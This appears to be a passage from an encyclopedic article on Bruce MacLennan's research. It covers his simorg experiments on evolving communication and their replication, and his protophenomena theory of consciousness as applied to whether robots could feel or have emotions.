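| | Communication blocked | Communication allowed | Communication and learning |
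|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in average score per 10,000 births, MacLennan and Burghardt | 0.37 | 9.72 | 37.1 |
| Rise in average score per 10,000 births, Noble and Cliff | 0.99 | 14.6 | 10.6 |
| Final average score, MacLennan and Burghardt | about 6.6 | 10.28 | 59.84 |
| Final average score, Noble and Cliff | 6.74 | 12.71 | 46.13 |
| Entropy in bits, MacLennan and Burghardt | 5.66 | 3.95 | 3.47 |
| Entropy in bits, Noble and Cliff | 4.96 | 3.36 | 4.45 |

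Noble and Cliff reproduced the main result. Scores rose faster when simorgs could communicate, and the symbols acquired regular uses. But they didn't reproduce the effect of learning. In their runs, populations with learning improved more slowly than those with communication alone, and their codes were less orderly. MacLennan's 1990 run had also produced a slightly less orderly code with learning, so the 1993 run seems to be the exception in how orderly its code was.

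Noble and Cliff couldn't find the source of the differences, but Crumpton had already found the source of one. When communication was blocked, MacLennan's program replaced the symbol after a simorg had responded to it but before recording the success. The denotation matrix therefore recorded the wrong symbol and looked more random than it should have. Crumpton's corrected program gave an entropy of 4.95, close to Noble and Cliff's 4.96. The mistake affected only the record, not the scores, but it made the original comparison exaggerate how much order communication had added, since some order appears without communication. Crumpton attributed that order to genetic drift, in which chance makes some actions more common in the population than others.

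Another difference may come from the number of turns. Simorgs had ten turns in each situation in the 1990 paper and in Crumpton's program, but only five in Noble and Cliff's. If MacLennan's program still used ten in 1993, his simorgs had more chances to repeat an answer that the learning rule had just supplied, which would help explain their higher final score.

Noble and Cliff then changed a seemingly unimportant detail, the order in which simorgs took their turns. MacLennan and Burghardt had said that their world had no geometry, but the order was fixed, so the simorgs in effect stood in a ring and mostly received signals from the same neighbours. When Noble and Cliff randomised the order at each step, the final average with learning fell from 46 to 22, while the rate of improvement roughly tripled and overtook that of communication alone. Whether learning helped communication evolve therefore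 depended on the order of turns, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about animals from the result.

Noble and Cliff also rejected one of MacLennan's interpretations of the untidy codes. He had suggested that a symbol with two uses might reflect two groups with different dialects, and that every simorg might even have its own. Noble and Cliff measured how similar the simorgs' tables were. After 5,000 births the tables were 75% to 85% identical, so dialects were still possible. After 20,000 or more they were about 99.5% identical and the codes were still ambiguous, so in the long runs, at least, the whole population shared one inefficient code.

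Their most damaging point is that the scoring rule gives no direct reward for emitting a symbol, so a population does best by emitting rarely and acting often. If every simorg emits symbol 4 when it is in situation 6 and otherwise always performs action 6, nearly every action succeeds. The average score is then 87.5, far higher than any in the table, even though the symbol never changes and so conveys no information.

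Noble and Cliff saw this strategy evolve fully only in smaller worlds, but the populations with eight situations seemed to be drifting towards it. By the end of a run, the most popular symbol made up 41% of use, compared with 12.5% for an even spread. Scores also tended to rise faster when simorgs had fewer symbols available, which would be unexpected if they needed a symbol for each situation. MacLennan's long run, with its suspiciously low entropy, fits this pattern.

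None of this invalidates the basic demonstration, which Noble and Cliff accepted. They objected that the experiment mixed too many questions together, including how symbols get their uses, when to signal and when to act, and how learning affects both. They recommended simpler simulations that varied one factor at a time. Noble repeated the criticism in his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems* (1998), and thanked MacLennan "for being such a good sport" about it.

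### Whether the signals meant anything to the simorgs

In *Making Meaning in Computers*, MacLennan (2007) maintained that "genuine (i.e., not simulated) meaningful communication" had evolved in these experiments. In 1990 he had answered the common objection that nothing inside a computer is real, since nobody gets wet in a simulated hurricane. He pointed out that a computer's states are real arrangements of matter and energy. If some of these arrangements persist because they exchange signals, the exchange is real too.

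The physical argument isn't enough alone, because it applies equally to the AI programs whose symbols MacLennan considered meaningless. The simorgs differ from those programs in their history. Their signals have the uses they do because those uses helped earlier simorgs survive, and no programmer decided that symbol 4 should go with situation 6. Despite his criticisms, Noble agreed on this point. He drew on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who defined a trait's proper function as whatever selection preserved it for, and accepted that behaviour evolved in a simulation has proper functions as much as anything in nature does.

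MacLennan concluded from this that the simorgs' signals have intrinsic intentionality, that is, they mean something to the simorgs themselves, even though he didn't think that simorgs were conscious. In 1990 he didn't even claim that they were alive.

That conclusion depends on the agent having something at stake, and the experimenter decides what that is. MacLennan wanted a world in which communication would evolve without being "overly 'rigged'", but he decided that matching another simorg's number would count as success and that both parties would benefit. Noble compared this to drivers settling on one side of the road, where coordination is unsurprising because everyone gains from it. Wagner and colleagues classed the simorgs as "nonsituated", meaning that they have no world of objects for their signals to refer to.

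Later researchers made the stakes less artificial. In Grim, Kokalis and colleagues' *Making Meaning Happen*, individuals gain points by feeding and lose them when a predator catches them in the open, with no points awarded for matching. Somebody still chose the scoring rule, though, and nothing matters to a simorg except through that rule, whereas a dog gets hungry whatever its breeder wants. This difference weakens one way MacLennan could be defended, which is to point out that breeders also choose which dogs reproduce, and nobody thinks that a bark therefore means something only to the breeder.

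## Consciousness and whether robots could feel, from 1995

MacLennan thought that signals could mean something to a simorg that has no experiences. If so, explaining meaning does not explain experience. He approached the problem of experience through the brain. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, his work on natural computation from the mid-1980s included an attempt to understand how brains represent information, and led him to collaborate with neuroscientists and philosophers.

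MacLennan drew on the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, who argued that consciousness accompanies the graded electrical activity in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, rather than the all-or-nothing impulses the neuron sends out. This view suited MacLennan, who already thought of the brain as computing with continuous quantities. In *The investigation of consciousness through phenomenology and neuroscience* (1995), a chapter in a volume edited by Pribram and Joseph King, he proposed an elementary unit of consciousness whose intensity corresponds to electrochemical activity in a synapse, the junction between two neurons. He followed it with a paper on the elements of consciousness in 1996 and turned to robots in 2005.

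### What consciousness could do for a robot

In *Consciousness*, MacLennan (2007) began with functional consciousness, the information processing and control that consciousness carries out, and asked what advantage it gave animals as they evolved. People walk, wash and drive mostly without thinking about it. If a walker's leg gets stuck, the automatic routine fails, and the walker starts paying attention to the leg and the ground. This deliberate control uses information from more sources than automatic control and more of the brain's resources. MacLennan therefore described consciousness as a specialised module for situations that automatic routines can't handle, and he expected conscious robots to use it sparingly.

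Another function is self-awareness, in the limited sense of treating one's own body as an object among others. A monkey moving fast through trees has to track where its body is, so its brain must reconcile several frames of reference, including ones centred on the world, the body and the head. A fast-moving robot has the same problem.

People also know things about their own minds, for example that they are clumsy when tired. Someone who notices that hitting people in anger turns out badly can learn to recognise the provocation and take deliberate control. MacLennan thought that a robot that can learn might need to supervise its own lower-level programs in a similar way.

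MacLennan thought these abilities would be difficult to build but posed no great philosophical problems. That seems right, since engineers can test for each one by watching what the robot does. But because these tests only observe behavior, they can't show whether the robot feels anything.

### Why experience is harder to explain

That further question is what David Chalmers called the Hard Problem, which is to explain how physical processes relate to subjective experience. In the 2009 chapter *Robots React, but Can They Feel?*, MacLennan illustrated it with the philosophers' "zombie", a being with normal brain processes and behaviour but no experience. If such a being seems possible, a full account of the brain's functions doesn't explain why people have experiences.

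Science usually sets private experience aside. Physicists separated the feeling of warmth from temperature, which anyone can measure, and then explained temperature by the motion of molecules. Nobody can set the feeling aside when it is the thing to explain. MacLennan called it a category mistake to try to reduce first-person experience to third-person objects or processes.

MacLennan proposed two parallel reductions instead. One breaks experience down into smaller elements of experience, and the other breaks brain activity down into smaller physical processes. Researchers then look for correspondences between the two.

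The first reduction needs phenomenology, the disciplined description of experience. MacLennan borrowed an example from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, in which somebody watches a die turn. The observer experiences a spotted cube, expects it to have a back and a certain weight, and may even take it as an invitation to gamble. Noticing all this takes training, and a careless description might instead mention black ellipses moving inside white parallelograms.

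Consciousness itself is harder to observe, because all observation goes through it. MacLennan compared it to a camera's aperture, which the camera can't photograph. A photographer can still learn about the aperture by varying it and seeing how brightness and focus change. He suggested studying consciousness in a similar way, in everyday and altered states as well as in meditation, where its content is simple.

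MacLennan expected trained observers with different theories to reach a consensus. There is some reason to doubt this, because early twentieth-century laboratories that used trained introspection couldn't agree on whether thought always involves images. He distinguished phenomenology from naive introspection, but the distinction helps only if phenomenologists can settle such disagreements better than those laboratories did.

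### Protophenomena

The parallel reduction starts from the brain's topographic maps, which also inspired some of MacLennan's work on computing. In parts of the visual cortex, each neuron responds to light from a small region of the visual field. Visual experience also has parts, such as the colour seen at each location. MacLennan divides the experience and the brain's map as far as possible, which gives a smallest piece of experience, the protophenomenon, and a matching place in the brain, its activity site. Protophenomena also make up moods, memories, intentions and inner speech.

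MacLennan estimated that a person's conscious state might contain 10 to 100 billion protophenomena, his term for the smallest units of experience. That range fits the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion, but not his 1995 proposal that each protophenomenon corresponds to a synapse. Neurons typically have thousands of synapses each, so the total would be in the trillions.

A protophenomenon has an intensity, which is how strongly it is present in consciousness, and no other property of its own. A protophenomenon of red and one of middle C therefore don't differ in themselves. MacLennan argued that the neurons behind them don't differ essentially either, and that what distinguishes them is their connections. The intensity of each protophenomenon depends on the recent intensities of thousands of others, and on influences from outside experience, such as signals from the eyes.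 In a simplified form, with $I_i$ for the intensity of protophenomenon $i$ and $x$ for the outside influences, this is

$$\frac{dI_i}{dt} = f_i(I_1, I_2, \ldots, I_n;\, x)$$

On this view, the pattern of dependence determines whether an experience is of red or of sound. It also explains why a pain seems to be in a toe, although the relevant neurons are in the head. Neurons that represent neighbouring parts of the body tend to be connected, and these connections give experience its spatial layout.

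MacLennan found support in experiments on ferrets by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur. Sur's group induced nerve fibres from the eye to connect, through the thalamus, to the auditory cortex in one hemisphere of newborn ferrets' brains. That cortex then developed maps of line orientation like those in normal visual cortex. MacLennan took physiological and behavioural tests to imply that the ferrets had visual experiences in their auditory cortex.

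The tests are good evidence that a region's connections largely determine what it does, but weaker evidence about experience, because a ferret can't describe what it sees. Anyone who doubts that experience follows function can accept the results and still doubt MacLennan's conclusion.

MacLennan also used the theory to answer the old puzzle of whether one person might see yellow where everyone else sees blue, and vice versa, without anybody finding out. He said no, because yellow is intrinsically the brightest hue, so somebody with the two colours swapped would report that blue was the brightest. High and low pitch can't be swapped undetectably either, because a tone that keeps getting lower eventually turns into a rhythm, at around 10 beats a second, and nothing similar happens at the high end.

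These examples rule out simple swaps, but not a person whose colours all feel different while keeping the same relations to one another and to everything else. MacLennan excludes that case only by assuming that qualities consist of relations, which is the point in dispute.

### Where the activity sites might be

In 2007 MacLennan tentatively assumed that the sites lie in the dendrites, but he didn't think anyone could yet identify them. They might be synapses or the cell bodies of neurons. Norman Cook had proposed the place where a neuron starts its outgoing impulse. When the neuron fires, several hundred thousand channels in the cell membrane open there, briefly exposing the cell to its surroundings.

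A more controversial proposal, from Johnjoe McFadden and others, connected consciousness with the electromagnetic field that the brain's activity produces. MacLennan worked out how many protophenomena such a field could support. He used a result of the physicist Dennis Gabor, that a signal of limited extent and bandwidth can carry only a limited number of independent elements of information. McFadden had put the field's spatial resolution at under a millimetre. If each square millimetre of cortex supports one element, and the cortex has an area of 2,200 cm², the total is

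$$\frac{2200\ \text{cm}^2}{(0.1\ \text{cm})^2} = 220{,}000$$

A resolution of 0.1 mm would raise the number to 22 million, still less than 1/450 of the low end of his estimate for neurons. If the sites were only in the field, experience would have to be far coarser than he had supposed. But he pointed out that sites could exist in both the field and the neurons.

### Three objections

A change in a single protophenomenon would normally go unnoticed, like a change in one pixel of a detailed picture, so it is fair to ask why anyone should believe protophenomena exist. MacLennan replied that nineteenth-century physicists couldn't observe atoms directly either, but still found atomic theory useful. He also conceded that protophenomena might make sense only for large masses of neurons, as air pressure makes sense only for large numbers of molecules.

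The comparison with atoms sets a high standard, because scientists accepted atomic theory for explaining measurements, such as the proportions in which chemicals combine, that people could check without first believing in atoms. The theory of protophenomena has had no comparable success so far.

Another objection is that billions of tiny units of experience might not add up to one mind. MacLennan answered that a chair is one object because its atoms are bound together and move together. Similarly, he thought, a unified experience is just many protophenomena whose intensities depend closely on one another, with no separate self to join them. As evidence, he cited operations that cut the roughly 800 million nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, which he said left two conscious minds in place of one. Since a surgeon could in principle cut the fibres gradually, he concluded that unity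 is a matter of degree.

Split-brain patients suggest that a unified mind needs a connected brain, but most theories of consciousness are compatible with that. The chair is a poor analogy for the rest of the problem. Once we know how its atoms hold together, we have nothing more to explain about why it is one chair, but we could know how all of a brain's protophenomena depend on one another and still wonder why there is one subject who has them.

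Because MacLennan supposed that all neurons have activity sites, he also had to explain why so much of the mind seems unconscious. Here he turned to the psychologist Carl Jung. He offered three explanations, which he thought could all be true:

- Protophenomena that vary without coordination may go unnoticed, like the random motion of air molecules when there is no wind.
- The brain may contain several loosely connected conscious minds, each of which seems unconscious to the others. This fitted Jung's observation that unconscious complexes can act like independent personalities.
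- Experience may occur in dendrites but not in axons, the fibres that carry impulses away. MacLennan suggested that axons hold Jung's archetypes, inherited patterns that have no content until they become conscious.

With three such different explanations available, it is hard to think of a finding about the unconscious that would count against the theory.

The last objection is that protophenomena seem unnecessary if physics can explain everything the brain does. MacLennan accepted that experience isn't causally self-contained, since physical causes such as alcohol or a stroke can change it. But he replied that a purely physical account leaves out the Hard Problem, and so doesn't explain a large body of evidence, experience itself.

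This is a good reason to study experience, but it doesn't show that experience causes anything. His view that a protophenomenon and its activity site are two aspects of one underlying reality gives a better answer. On that view, a pain has whatever effects the matching brain process has, because they are the same event. But the theory may then predict no behaviour that neuroscience wouldn't predict without it, which makes protophenomena even harder to test.

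### Whether a robot would feel

Under the theory, a robot could feel only if its parts had protophenomena and those protophenomena depended on one another in the right way.

MacLennan illustrated the first condition with liquids. Water is liquid because its molecules have certain properties, such as attraction at close range, and other substances with those properties can be liquid too. If protophenomena also depend on some physical property, anything with that property will have them.

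The answer for robots therefore depends on which property it is. If electrochemical processes in the cell body are enough, engineers might build a device that reproduces them. If only certain neurotransmitters count, researchers would have to find out what is special about those before they could say whether a robot could feel. If Cook is right, the property may require a living cell that maintains itself as separate from its surroundings, which would rule out ordinary electronics.

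Chalmers had suggested a much more permissive criterion, under which any physically realised information space might have an experiential side. Such a space is, roughly, any physical system with distinguishable states that affect what happens next, and a robot's brain would certainly contain such systems. MacLennan concluded that if this proposal is correct, a robot with functional consciousness and intrinsic intentionality would very probably have subjective experience too. In his words, there would be "somebody home". Elsewhere in the same paper he wrote that experience would "seem to be inevitable" in a robot organised to carry out the functions of consciousness, a stronger claim than his argument supports.

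MacLennan distinguished panpsychism, which he took to mean that consciousness is everywhere, from panprotophenomenalism, the weaker claim that elementary subjectivity accompanies all physical processes. He explicitly denied that panprotophenomenalism implies that computers or the earth are conscious. Even if it is true, a computer's protophenomena might never combine into an experience.

The gap in the argument is in the second condition. In MacLennan's theory, the structure of experience follows the physical connections between activity sites. But machines can carry out the same function with very different connections. A digital computer can simulate a network of neurons by updating them one at a time on a single processor, whose wiring looks nothing like the network. It isn't clear that the protophenomena of such a machine would combine as those of a brain do. The argument is stronger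 for a neurocomputer with a separate physical part for each neuron, the kind of machine MacLennan had wanted AI to use since 1987.

### Robot emotions and suffering

MacLennan gave two reasons for caring whether robots could feel. First, people often base rights on the capacity to suffer, and some once justified vivisection by calling animals "just machines". Most people now accept that cattle can suffer but are less sure about lobsters and oysters, and he expected similar uncertainty about sophisticated robots, especially any made of organic materials. Second, he thought that if we can't explain why a robot does or doesn't have experiences, we don't understand our own consciousness very well.

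In the 2009 chapter he applied this to emotions. Something that works like fear could help a robot protect itself by reorganising its behaviour when it is in danger. He thought that whether the robot would feel afraid depended on unanswered empirical questions about human consciousness. But he concluded that a robot would need a rich representation of its body and internal physical state to feel emotions, and that this representation would be useful even to a robot that felt nothing.

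In *Ethical Treatment of Robots and the Hard Problem of Robot Emotions* (2014), MacLennan argued that many autonomous robots will need a wide range of emotions. He defined an emotion as a state that a reward or punishment evokes and that reinforces behaviour. Such a state links many possible causes to many possible responses. For example, a robot might come to "fear" several different threats and then hide, flee or call for help, without a separate rule for each combination. The robot's equivalent of a racing heart might be a faster clock rate or a change in how it uses power.

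None of these functions obviously requires feeling, but MacLennan thought feeling would matter for how robots and people treat each other. He expected robots to be more likely to treat us well if they could empathise with our suffering, and he found empathy more compelling when it includes feeling. However, if robots could feel, people could wrong them by making them suffer.

On 9 August 2015, Emerj (2015) released an interview in which MacLennan talked about robots and the brain. In the written summary, *United Neurons Stand Strong, Divided Neurons Fall*, he credits philosophers with some of the original impetus for studying the brain. He also stresses embodiment, the idea that intelligence needs a rich body that can sense and change its environment. His model for robotics is a dog leaping to catch a frisbee, which it does with neurons accurate to only about one digit. The summary touches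 only briefly on ethical questions and contains no opinion on whether machines could be conscious.

MacLennan was an emeritus professor by September 2023, when Third Eye Drops interviewed him about consciousness, Jung and Platonism. In *Theurgy in Jung and Neoplatonism* (2025), he again used first-person descriptions of experience, this time to compare Jung's imaginative encounters, which Jung had recorded in notebooks as they happened, with ancient rituals for contacting the gods. He found that Jung often descended into darkness and met unpredictable figures, while the rituals usually led upward towards light. MacLennan doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he thinks large language models could have experiences.
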